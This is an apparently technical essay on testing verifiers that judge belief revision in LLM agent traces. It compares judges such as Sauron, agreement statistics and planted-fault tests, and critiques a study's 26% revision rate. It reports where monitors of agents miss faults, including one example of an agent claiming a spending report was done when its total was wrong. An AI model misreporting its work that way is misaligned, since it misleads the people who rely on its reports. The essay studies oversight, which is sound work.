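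The detector recorded a shift in 6.3% of all traces, but this overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. For the smallest model, the rate was 1.2% on crosswords, 2.6% on mathematics and 14.3% on sliding-block puzzles.

People read 100 mathematics traces without cues to see what the phrase list had missed, and found no qualifying shifts. But finding none in 100 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is higher than the detector's rate of 2.6%. If a qualifying shift had to include an explicit cue, as in the judge's prompt, the check could not have found silent shifts anyway.

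The comparison with human labels was also small, covering only 20 traces. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the annotators on 18 of them. Pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. In one of the 20, a model concludes that two numbers are equal, finds that the problem requires one to be smaller, and starts looking for other combinations. GPT-4o recorded a shift, but someone looking for a change of method could reasonably disagree.

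d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also compared this detector with two others. At one setting in mathematics, the phrase list alone flagged 1.20% of traces, the phrase list with the judge flagged 0.30%, and a stricter definition flagged 0.08%. The stricter definition also required that the model had failed the problem earlier in training and did better when it shifted. The order makes sense, but the absolute rates are doubtful, because the paper elsewhere gives 2.17% for the judge at the same setting. The judge cannot flag more traces than the phrase list passes to it, so the figures must come from different data or different versions of the detector.

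In mathematics, the smallest model was right in 14% of traces with an announced shift and 33% of those without one. Some of this gap arises because harder problems cause more shifts, but a gap of about 8 percentage points remains when comparing attempts at the same problem. Shifts that the model didn't announce may be different.

### Verifiers that query the trace and the final state

Sauron, the agentic verifier that Sanayei and colleagues built, keeps the trace and the final state of the environment outside the judge's prompt and retrieves small pieces as needed instead of reading the transcript from start to finish.

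In Sauron, a small model first groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence. For each group, a larger model called the investigator searches the trace, opens individual events, checks which of two events came first, reads files and can run code on copies of them. It submits each finding as a claim with the exact location of the source. Code checks simple claims, such as those about a stored value. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation, and it sees only the claim and the cited passage. The investigator can then propose a verdict, which Sauron accepts only if verified claims support it.

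In one example, an agent had to update a spending report and replied only that the report was done. The investigator found an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved. Finding the error required comparing the final state with the trace, because neither the reply nor the report revealed it on its own.

Sanayei and colleagues tested several verifiers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 637 pairs of runs in which only one run per pair had a planted fault. Gandalf is an agentic judge that normally inspects only the final state and the agent's reply. Autorubric is an ordinary judge that normally reads only the request and the reply. The table shows how they did when they also received the full trace as text.

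| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric with the trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf with the trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |

Without the trace, Autorubric detected 51% of the faults and raised false alarms on 68% of the clean runs, which is worse than random guessing.

On the 2,586 human-labelled criteria, which came from 100 runs by a personal assistant, Sauron had an F1 of 0.96 and cost $298 in total. Gandalf scored 0.92 and cost $388, and Autorubric scored 0.65 and cost $76. Gandalf and Autorubric used their normal inputs, which gave them less information than Sauron had.

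Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed. Removing the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Putting the entire trace in the prompt instead of querying it raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost, so querying mainly saves money. Removing the check on claims cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03, a loss that a builder with a small budget might reasonably accept.

Belief revision will probably be harder and more expensive to score than these results suggest. To conclude that an agent never gave up a hypothesis, a verifier has to look through the rest of the trace, because one search that returns nothing is not enough. Sauron had a similar problem on TRAIL, a set of 148 traces with real errors, where ruling out a type of error can mean reading the whole trace. Running Sauron on TRAIL cost $841, about twice as much as running the simpler judges. In research tasks,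 it located 73% of the errors and got both the location and the type right for 44%. In programming tasks, the figures were 43% and 10%. It still did better than the other judges, but far worse than it did on the planted faults.

A query also cannot return a belief that the agent never recorded. In the silver and lead trace, Sauron could confirm that the precipitate dissolved before the agent answered lead, but not when the agent stopped believing in silver. If the agent kept a notebook, the final state would help. For example, a verifier might find that the notebook still listed silver as the working hypothesis after the agent had answered lead.

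Tools also help judges with simpler designs. In *AJ-Bench*, tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek beat every judge that had none, and GPT-5 mini beat all but Gemini 3 Pro. Shi et al. chose tasks where the environment contains useful evidence, so other tasks may not show gains of about 13 points. You et al. compared agentic judges on benchmarks that mostly test preferences between answers, and found uneven gains.

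### Asking once what changed

A verifier that judges each step separately may fail because the correct verdict on one step depends on other steps. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) studies this problem in agents whose users change a request halfway through. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is everything after it. A model that considers the rating filter alone wrongly keeps the old result because the rating requirement hasn't changed.

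Chowdhury proves that a fixed rule that uses only a step's own requirement cannot always avoid this mistake without also discarding good work. Two plans can look identical at that step even when only one of them has an outdated earlier step.

The alternative is to ask the model only what the user changed and let code work out which results depend on that change. On artificial plans designed to contain many such dependencies, three models that judged each step separately recovered 28%, 0% and 4% of the possible savings from reusing old results. When Chowdhury also told them whether each step's direct inputs were still valid, they recovered 52%, 60% and 15%. With all three models, asking only about the change and letting code trace the dependencies recovered 100%.

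How step-by-step judging compares with asking once depends on the task. In a travel-planning benchmark, asking once recovered 90% of the savings when the user's request was indirect, compared with 44% for step-by-step judging. In another benchmark, whose goals were mostly separate checklist items, step-by-step judging recovered 98.5% and kept an outdated result in only one of 150 cases.

A verifier for belief revision could use the same division of labor, although Chowdhury was not scoring traces. A model would decide which hypothesis a tool output refutes, and code would find the later steps that still depend on that hypothesis. If an agent assumes that the ion is silver and calculates the mass of silver in the sample, the calculation becomes invalid when heating rules out silver, even though the arithmetic is correct. A judge that reads only the calculation would miss the problem. The method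 needs a record of which steps depend on which, and ordinary traces rarely contain one. A mistake in the model's single decision would also spread to every step that depends on it.

### Trained step scorers

Trained step scorers developed from work on mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model to predict which ones were correct. The highest-scoring solution became the answer. The training labels were easy to produce because a program could compare each final answer with the known one, but a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer counted as correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels of individual steps.

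Human labels are expensive, so builders also get labels in two other ways. One is to restart a model from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the step is useful, but not whether the agent changed its mind, and with agents the builder has to restore the environment before each attempt. The other is to use a language-model judge, which can label many steps quickly, but a scorer trained on those labels also learns the judge's errors.

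Advani used his judges' step scores, which he averages into a Reasoning Integrity Score, to train a very small neural network as a verifier. The network has about 300,000 parameters and predicts whether a whole trace is flawed, without scoring the steps. Its inputs are 384 numbers that represent the text's meaning and 7 that describe its structure, such as its length and number of steps. It runs in 5 to 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, about 100 times faster than the judges.

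Advani tested the network on traces kept out of training. Of the traces the network labeled flawed, the judges had also labeled 88% flawed, and the network found 87% of all the traces the judges labeled flawed. These figures measure how closely the network matches the judges, not how well it recognizes bad reasoning. The paper's main text describes the judges as three models that gave graded scores, but its supplement lists two different models and a yes-or-no prompt.

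The number of steps may also make the task too easy. One wrong step can make a short trace flawed but not a longer one, so the network can use length to predict the label. The same question could also appear in both the training and test data, because different models had answered the same questions and Advani split the data by trace.

A scorer trained to recognize correct steps would be a poor detector of belief revision. Every step in the silver and lead trace is acceptable. Silver is a reasonable first guess, the white precipitate fits it, and heating is a good test. The scores would stay high throughout, so they wouldn't show the change from silver to lead.

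A builder could instead train a scorer on occasions that people or language-model judges have labelled by whether the agent revised a belief. The scorer would also learn the labellers' defaults. If the labels came from a detector like d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's, which marks every trace without a cue as FALSE, the scorer would learn to assume that an agent hasn't revised a belief unless it announces the revision.

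## Testing a verifier before trusting it

To measure how often a verifier is right, its builder needs traces whose correct labels are known. People can label real traces, or the builder can plant faults in traces. Testing on real traces shows how the verifier performs on the kind of traces it was built for, but people make labelling mistakes, and a rare behaviour may appear only a few times in hundreds of traces. The builder knows the correct labels for planted faults and can make as many as needed, but they may not resemble what agents really do.

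### Labels from people

People should label traces without seeing the verifier's labels, because a suggested label is easy to accept. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model can suggest labels for a person to correct. This saves time, but the resulting labels are a poor test of that model, since the person will probably leave some of its mistakes uncorrected.

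For *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the researcher labelled 100 randomly drawn trials without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge did not know which trials had a planted fault. The possible labels were that the agent did not react, acknowledged a problem, or noticed something odd and explained it away. The researcher and the judge disagreed on 32 of the 92 trials that both labelled, and in 19 of those disagreements the researcher chose "acknowledged" and the judge chose "explained away". This showed that the distinction between those two labels was unreliable, so the researcher merged them, which raised agreement to 85.9%.

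The builder needs a random sample of traces to estimate a verifier's error rates on the whole set. Hand-picked traces are good for finding out how the verifier fails, but clear examples make it look better than it is and difficult ones make it look worse.

Someone who checks only the cases a verifier flagged can estimate how many flags are false alarms, but not how many revisions the verifier missed. Suppose a verifier labels 1,000 occasions for revising and flags 200 of them as revisions. A person checks 100 of the flagged cases and finds that 80 are revisions, then checks 100 of the 800 unflagged cases and finds that 10 are. The verifier probably found about 160 revisions in total and missed about 80, so its sensitivity is about 67%. Pooling the 200 checked cases without scaling them up would give 80 out of 90, or 89%.

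According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Checking a few negatives may not be enough to fix it. The simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that the standard corrections work poorly when there are few false negatives. If a sample contains only one missed revision, finding a second by chance doubles the estimated number of misses.

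A verifier's measured agreement with humans also depends on who the labellers are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so random error does not explain the gap. A report should therefore state who the labellers were. For the silver and lead trace, they would need to know the relevant chemistry.

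Even careful readers miss defects. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people separately looked for defects in 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. Two people who work separately and then settle their disagreements should produce better labels than either would alone.

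### Percent agreement, kappa and PABAK

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of cases that two labellers label the same way. Cohen's kappa compares it with $p_e$, the agreement that would occur by chance if each labeller assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that chance agreement is one half. With two labels, it is simply $2p_o - 1$.

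These measures can differ greatly when a label is rare. In this invented example, a person reads 500 traces and finds a belief revision in 15 of them. Verifiers A and B label the same traces, and a third program labels every one "no revision".

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Always "no revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions found (of 15) | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 485) | 19 | 33 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 93.4% | 93.4% | 97.0% |
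| Cohen's kappa | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Verifier A labels 20 traces as revisions and the person labels 15, so the chance agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{20}{500}\cdot\frac{15}{500} + \frac{480}{500}\cdot\frac{485}{500} = 0.9324,$$

and kappa is $(0.934 - 0.9324)/(1 - 0.9324)$, or 0.02.

A's labels matched the person's on 93.4% of traces, but nearly all of those traces contained no revision, so this agreement doesn't show that A can recognize one. B has the same percent agreement and found every revision, and the program that never finds a revision has the highest agreement.

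The kappa of 0.02 means that A agreed with the person hardly more often than random labelling would have. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 15 revisions. If A had found four more, kappa would have been 0.23. Kappa also depends on how common revisions are, so a low value does not always mean that the verifier is bad. A verifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the traces contain a revision, but 0.49 when 3% do.

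Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is percent agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of ways to survey streets, recommends reporting it alongside kappa, which at least alerts readers that a low kappa may come from a rare label.

Giving the agreement on each label separately is more informative. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the formula for positive agreement as $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ is the number of cases that both labellers marked "yes" and $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of disagreement. For A, positive agreement is 6% and the equivalent figure for "no" is 97%, which shows that A fails on the "yes" labels.

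*BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, closely resembles the example. Two raters each approved 95% of the question-answer pairs and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of −0.01 and a PABAK of 0.81. These figures imply that they both rejected the same pair only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers do not claim high agreement beyond chance, and they kept only the pairs that both raters approved.

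The rule for re-checking in the calculator study had a similar problem, with 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.29. The 95.7% agreement that Ríos-García and colleagues report is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

When a report gives both percent agreement and kappa, they should cover the same cases. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on comparisons between two answers. On one benchmark, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but correcting for that would only reduce 85% agreement to a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie. If kappa includes those ties, they probably explain much of the remaining gap.

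### Planted faults and clean twins

In an ordinary study, it is hard to tell whether an odd result comes from the agent or from the verifier. Mohammadi avoided this problem by replacing the customer-support agent with a script that always handles the request correctly. A program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed the changed calls. Each faulty run is therefore paired with the same run without the fault.

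Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean twins that it flags. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. The judge that read only the request and the reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected the faults, because its input was identical for the clean twins. It flagged the twins just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero.

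Across all six types, paired discrimination was +0.16 for this judge, +0.83 for the same model when it read the full trace and checked every step, and −0.01 for the smaller model that flagged almost everything. The judge's +0.16 is lower than the 0.28 difference between its overall flag rates on faulty and clean runs because many faults were in scenarios it tended to flag anyway, and pairing removes that effect.

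Mohammadi also separated the effect of what the model read from the effect of what it was told to check. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, the model's paired discrimination was zero whenever it read only the reply, even if it was told to check each step. Discrimination rose to +0.69 when the model read every step but was asked only about the reply, and to +1.00 when it read every step and was told to check each one.

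The same judge usually missed invented promises added to the reply. It flagged a promised voucher in 8 of 8 runs, but flagged the other three invented sentences in only 1 of 42 runs. The judge would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the voucher, so planted faults need varied wording.

Clean cases also show the effect of incomplete input. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judged 30 steps with an error and 30 comparison steps. When tool calls were missing, it flagged 22 error steps and 23 comparison steps. With the calls restored, it flagged 20 error steps and 7 comparison steps. On the error steps alone, the incomplete input would seem slightly better.

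Studies of agents need clean controls for the same reason. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the judge recorded that agents noticed 91.3% of announced errors and 58.8% of silent ones. But it also recorded a problem in 26.8% of the trials with no planted fault, where the tool call it checked had succeeded. Subtracting that baseline leaves 64.5 percentage points for announced errors and 32 for silent ones, so agents seem to notice silent errors about half as often as announced ones, rather than about two thirds as often.

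The test environments also produce some real errors of their own, such as failed logins, and an agent that mentions one is correct. The 26.8% therefore excludes trials in which the checked call returned such an error. The problems recorded in the remaining trials may be false alarms by the agents or mistakes by the judge. Mohammadi's scripted agent removes this uncertainty, but it can't show how real agents react to errors.

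### Damaged traces

A builder can also damage a good trace and test whether a judge prefers the original. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to do this, including changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and cutting the trace off halfway. Another adds repeated steps, to catch judges that favor longer traces.

KC reports results for one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on damaged text answers, but none for damaged traces. The judge preferred the original answer to the damaged one in 66% of its choices in Swahili and up to 83.5% in Hindi. When KC swapped the order of the two answers, the judge gave the same verdict in only 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the language. Each language had ten original answers, so the differences between languages are uncertain.

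*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges on traces from a research agent. A language model planted one fault in the agent's reasoning, tool use or final report, and two people confirmed that the fault was in the altered version and not in the original. Each judge then scored the two versions separately. The best judge scored the original higher in 45.7% of pairs for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports.

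A tie counted as a failure, which may be why these figures look worse than random guessing. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning, which would be very unlikely unless it gave the two versions the same score almost every time. The results show that the judges often failed to penalize a fault, but they are weaker evidence about whether the judges preferred the faulty version.

When a test plants a fault, its labels cover only that fault, so a verifier that catches a different error can appear to raise a false alarm. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in material that models used to answer questions. A judge sometimes flagged an answer that had avoided the false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found another real error in 22 of the answers. Of the other three, two had the wrong automatic label and one was unclear, and none was a confirmed false alarm.

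Planted faults can also be easier to detect than real ones. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 support requests, and the rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped too early. The judge that checked every step flagged 6 of these 13 runs, but 44 of the 50 with planted early stops. The planted runs ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request. In the 7 real runs the judge missed, the agent's reply sounded as if it had resolved the request.

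To test a verifier on belief revision, a builder would plant evidence and the agent's reactions to it. In one twin of the silver and lead trace, the precipitate would still dissolve but the agent would answer silver, which is a missed revision. In another, the agent would guess lead at step 1 and have nothing to revise. A third could add the thought "so it isn't silver" after step 4. The verifier should label the revision in the original trace as silent and the one in the third twin as stated.

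### A deployed judge with very low recall

Zhang and colleagues tested the judge built into a deployed ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, people found nine recurring problems and the judge caught two of them (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In another batch of 100, people confirmed 23 defects and the judge flagged nothing. The conversations came from a test program weighted toward difficult requests, so the rates would differ for ordinary customers.

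Most of the missed problems involved several turns, such as the agent losing track of what was in the cart. But the language model had noticed many possible problems, and wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation of an order. The rubric had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, and the model put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

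The low recall therefore describes the whole system, and the judge's own recall is unknown. The judge may also have raised many false alarms. It wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas the two people who read 80 conversations together found defects in only 20%. The samples may not be comparable, and the people may have missed some defects, but the gap is large. A builder should test both the judge's notes and the label that enters the reported rate. A belief-revision rubric with no category for silent revisions could fail to count them in the same way.

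### Why agreement between models is not enough

Huang and colleagues had two models label the same six traces. The models agreed on 91% of the answers (kappa 0.82), but that is only 20 of 22, and there were no human labels to check the matching answers against. Two models that both count every "wait" as a belief revision would agree perfectly and make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models share mistakes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

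$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible answers.

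A judge can also give consistent scores that are wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges whose reliability they measured, but also the strongest bias towards answers in a particular position. When pairs are shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B repeated its exact score in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well than Qwen's.

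### A test procedure

The following procedure tests a verifier that labels occasions for revising. The sample sizes are suggestions for a study of moderate size.

1. Fix the definition, prompt, model and code, and write down the pass criteria before anyone sees the results.
2. Set aside traces that nobody used to develop the verifier. Find the occasions for revising from the tool outputs, without using the verifier's labels.
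3. Divide the occasions into those the verifier flagged as revisions and those it didn't, and divide each group by agent and task. Draw at random from every group, with at least 100 flagged and 200 unflagged occasions in total.
4. Have two people label all of them separately, without the verifier's labels. Report their agreement, then settle the differences. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before the verifier does.
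5. Plant at least 50 cases of each important kind, such as silent and missed revisions, in varied wording and each with a clean twin.
6. Scale the human-labelled results back up to the size of each group, and calculate sensitivity and specificity with intervals for each agent. Report the planted cases separately.

The number of true revisions limits how precisely the builder can measure sensitivity. In a simple random sample, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way with 60 revisions, and about 5 with 250. Scaling up the unflagged sample widens the margin, because each missed revision found there stands for several others. Measuring specificity precisely requires many clean cases. Mohammadi's best judge flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only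 55% of its flags would be right. With no false alarms in 300 clean runs, the upper limit would fall to about 1%.

A single agreement threshold is a poor test of a verifier. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between a judge and people. That equals 85% raw agreement. A verifier that always answers "no" would reach it whenever the behaviour occurs in 15% of cases or fewer.

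It is better to set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, based on how common the behaviour is likely to be. If agents revise their beliefs on 5% of occasions, a verifier with 95% specificity will produce about as many false alarms as there are revisions. If they revise on 20% to 50% of occasions, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are reasonable minimums, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals should not be far below them. If the verifier is used to compare agents, it should also have similar error rates on each one, or its errors could make agents appear to differ when they don't.

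The builder should repeat the test after any change to the system. When Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge with the same prompt and model on newer software, the rates at which it flagged faults it couldn't see fell from 34%–76% to 20%–26%. A verifier that fails needs new traces for its next test, because the builder will have used the old ones to improve it.

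## How one study arrived at a 26% belief-revision rate

The 26% figure is one result of a study in which Ríos-García and colleagues ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks, partly to find out how much an agent's success depends on its model and how much on its harness. To calculate the belief-revision rate, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each of a few hundred traces into a graph, then searched the graphs for predefined patterns.

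### The agents and their tasks

The tasks covered eight domains. In four, the method is largely known and the agent has to carry it out: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training a program to predict a material's properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three others require the agent to form and test hypotheses: working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metal ions in a solution, and inferring a hidden network of resistors from measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, falls between these two groups.

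The agents used GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) or the open model GPT-OSS-120B, so they were well behind the agents of late 2026. Each model ran in two harnesses, ReAct and one that sends tool calls through a structured interface, and had 20 to 40 model calls per task. In ReAct, Claude averaged 60% on the easiest ion-identification tasks and 28% on the hardest, while GPT-4o averaged 6% and 0%.

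The graph analysis used only ReAct traces, because they contain written reasoning. It covered 626 traces, according to the appendix, or about 2.5% of the 25,000 runs. Ríos-García and colleagues chose them to balance domains, models and levels of difficulty, so the 26% rate applies to that mix and not to the full set of runs.

### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both one of the agents and the annotator. In its first pass as annotator, it labelled the steps of each trace as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement (an interpretation of a result), commitment (an answer the agent has settled on without full support) or final answer. Routine tool calls, such as copying a file, got a neutral label. The prompt required the annotator to label every tool output as evidence.

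In a second pass, the annotator drew links between the labelled steps. The prompt allowed only these:

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| tests | Hypothesis or judgement | Test |
| observes | Test | Evidence |
| informs | Evidence or judgement | Hypothesis, judgement or commitment |
| contradicts | Evidence or judgement | Hypothesis |
| updates to | Hypothesis | Later hypothesis |
| competes with | Hypothesis | Hypothesis |

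Ríos-García and colleagues then defined 7 productive patterns and 11 breakdowns as small arrangements of steps and links. A trace contains a "refutation-driven belief revision" if evidence triggers an update from one hypothesis to a new one. It is a "fixed belief trace" if the agent never revises a hypothesis. It shows "evidence non-uptake" if the agent never used some of the evidence it collected, which appears in the graph as evidence with no outgoing link.

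The main text describes updating a belief as a kind of step, and the project's website, LamaLab's *Corral*, also lists "Update" as a label. But the prompt printed in the appendix has no such label. The graph shows a revision only as a link between two hypotheses, so it shows none when an agent abandons a hypothesis without proposing another.

The silver and lead trace would probably fail this test. "The ion is probably silver" is a hypothesis, and the dissolving precipitate is evidence. The annotator's prompt ruled out outside knowledge, so the annotator could record that the evidence contradicts silver only if the agent said so. Lead appears only as a final answer, and the rules allow no links to or from final answers. The graph would most likely show a fixed belief and some ignored evidence, even though the agent correctly moved from silver to lead.

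If the agent had added "so it isn't silver" after heating the mixture, the annotator could have linked that judgement to the silver hypothesis as a contradiction. But without a second hypothesis in the trace, the graph would show a contradiction that the agent never repaired, which counts as another breakdown. A strict rule like this is reasonable for studying whether agents reason explicitly, as scientists are supposed to, but it is a poor way to find out how often they change their minds.

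### The reported rates

These are the main rates, as shares of traces. The appendix gives the rates for each model as averages across domains.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revised after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| Some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
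| Contradiction never repaired | 23% | 24% | 8% | Not given |

For each model, the rates for "belief revised after a refutation" and "no hypothesis ever revised" add up to between 95% and 99%, so the headline figures of 26% and 71% are close to being one measurement reported twice. Nearly every trace with an "updates to" link therefore counted as a refutation-driven revision, and anything that makes the annotator miss this link lowers the 26% almost directly.

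The denominator includes traces in which nothing refuted a hypothesis. Half of the domains mainly involve carrying out a known procedure, so a competent agent may have nothing to revise.

The table allows a rough estimate of how often agents revised a belief in traces with a recorded refutation. Claude revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. At most 64% of its traces therefore contained either, so Claude revised a belief in at least 41 out of 64 of those, or nearly two thirds. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS. These estimates are biased upward, because the annotator could record a refutation only if the trace spelled it out, and an agent that overlooks a refutation is unlikely to spell it out. The true rate at which agents revise a belief each time it is refuted could be much lower, but the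 26% doesn't measure that rate either.

GPT-OSS distorts the overall figures. It left evidence unused in far fewer traces than the other two models, probably because it had less evidence to use. Across the study, 41% of its traces contained malformed output, such as missing tags in ReAct. In ReAct it scored 0 on both the surface-building and property-prediction tasks, while in the other harness it scored 1.00 and 0.80. An agent whose tool calls keep failing gets little evidence that it could ignore or use to revise a belief. The average revision rate of the other two models is 31%.

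### Missing links

In both passes, the prompt instructed the annotator to omit a label or link if uncertain. An omitted "updates to" link removes a revision, and an omitted "informs" link makes evidence look ignored. Every tool output automatically became evidence, so the graphs contained all of the evidence but only the links the annotator was sure of. This would raise the rate of ignored evidence and lower the rate of revision. The instruction doesn't inflate every breakdown, though, because an unrepaired contradiction can be found only if the annotator draws the "contradicts" link.

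The permitted links also left out some ordinary uses of evidence, because none led from evidence to a test. If an agent retrieves a crystal structure and passes it straight to a simulation, the annotator can record this use only if the agent wrote some interpretation of the structure. A message confirming that a file was saved is evidence too, but agents seldom have a reason to comment on one.

This may be why ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82% of traces) and least common in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). Ríos-García and colleagues conclude instead that agents reason in the same undisciplined way whatever the task requires.

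A program also deleted 2,822 links of kinds that the rules did not allow, according to the appendix. That is four or five per trace if they all came from the 626 traces. The appendix doesn't break them down by kind, but some may have recorded genuine uses of evidence.

One of the study's examples of ignored evidence is debatable, because the agent did use the evidence, though badly. The agent was working out a molecule's structure and retrieved a list of 20 candidates, including the correct one. It wrote in one message that it could see several candidates, and in a later one that it was looking back at the list to focus on those with methyl ester groups. It then simulated the spectrum of a methyl ester. The annotator drew no link from the list and extracted nothing from the first of those two messages, although its prompt required at least one label for every message.

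The paper reports that an agent preparing a molecular simulation never revised its mistaken belief that the directory `/potentials/SW` was a file. But the script for a later run used `/potentials/SW/Si.sw`, the path to a file inside that directory, so the agent seems to have corrected its mistake without saying so. It then blamed the next error on the heating rate, and the annotator recorded this explanation as a separate hypothesis.

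### Windows of twenty messages

The annotator read each trace in windows of 20 messages, with a new window starting every 15 messages. An agent's output and the tool's reply are separate messages, so a window covers about ten rounds. Two thirds of the messages in a long trace therefore appear in only one window, contrary to the paper's statement that each message appears in several.

Suppose that the annotator can link two messages only if some window contains both. The windows begin at messages 0, 15, 30 and so on. Messages 9 and 19 are both in the first window, but messages 10 and 20 share no window, and neither do the next four pairs that are ten apart. Messages 15 and 25 are together again, in the second window. So 5 of every 15 pairs, or one third, can never be linked. For messages $d$ apart, the share is

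$$\frac{d-5}{15} \quad \text{for } 5 \le d \le 20.$$

The chance that two messages don't share a window rises to two thirds when they are 15 apart, and messages 20 or more apart never share one. Ten messages are about five rounds, and an agent can easily hold a wrong hypothesis for that long before evidence contradicts it.

All this matters only if links cannot cross windows, which the paper leaves unclear. The second pass used "the same windowing as in stage 1", and its prompt supplied a window of messages and a list of labelled steps. No link could cross windows if the list covered only that window, but a list covering the whole trace would have let the annotator link a new hypothesis to one from an earlier window, because it included a short version of each step. The code that Ríos-García and colleagues published should settle the question.

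Even if links cannot cross between windows, the loss would be smaller than the formula suggests. A trace of 20 messages or fewer fits in one window, so its links have no boundary to cross. In longer traces, an agent that restates its hypothesis gives the annotator a more recent step to link.

### One instance marks the whole trace

A trace counts as ignoring evidence if the annotator finds even one unused tool output, however many others the agent used. As with false alarms in step-by-step judging, small chances add up over a long trace. If the annotator had an independent 5.5% chance of leaving each output without a link, 68% of traces with 20 outputs would count as ignoring evidence, the same as the reported rate. Agents could therefore have used about 19 of every 20 outputs and still received that score. With 10 outputs per trace, the rate would be 43%. The real outputs were surely not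 independent, but the calculation shows that the 68% rate is a poor guide to the share of evidence that agents ignored.

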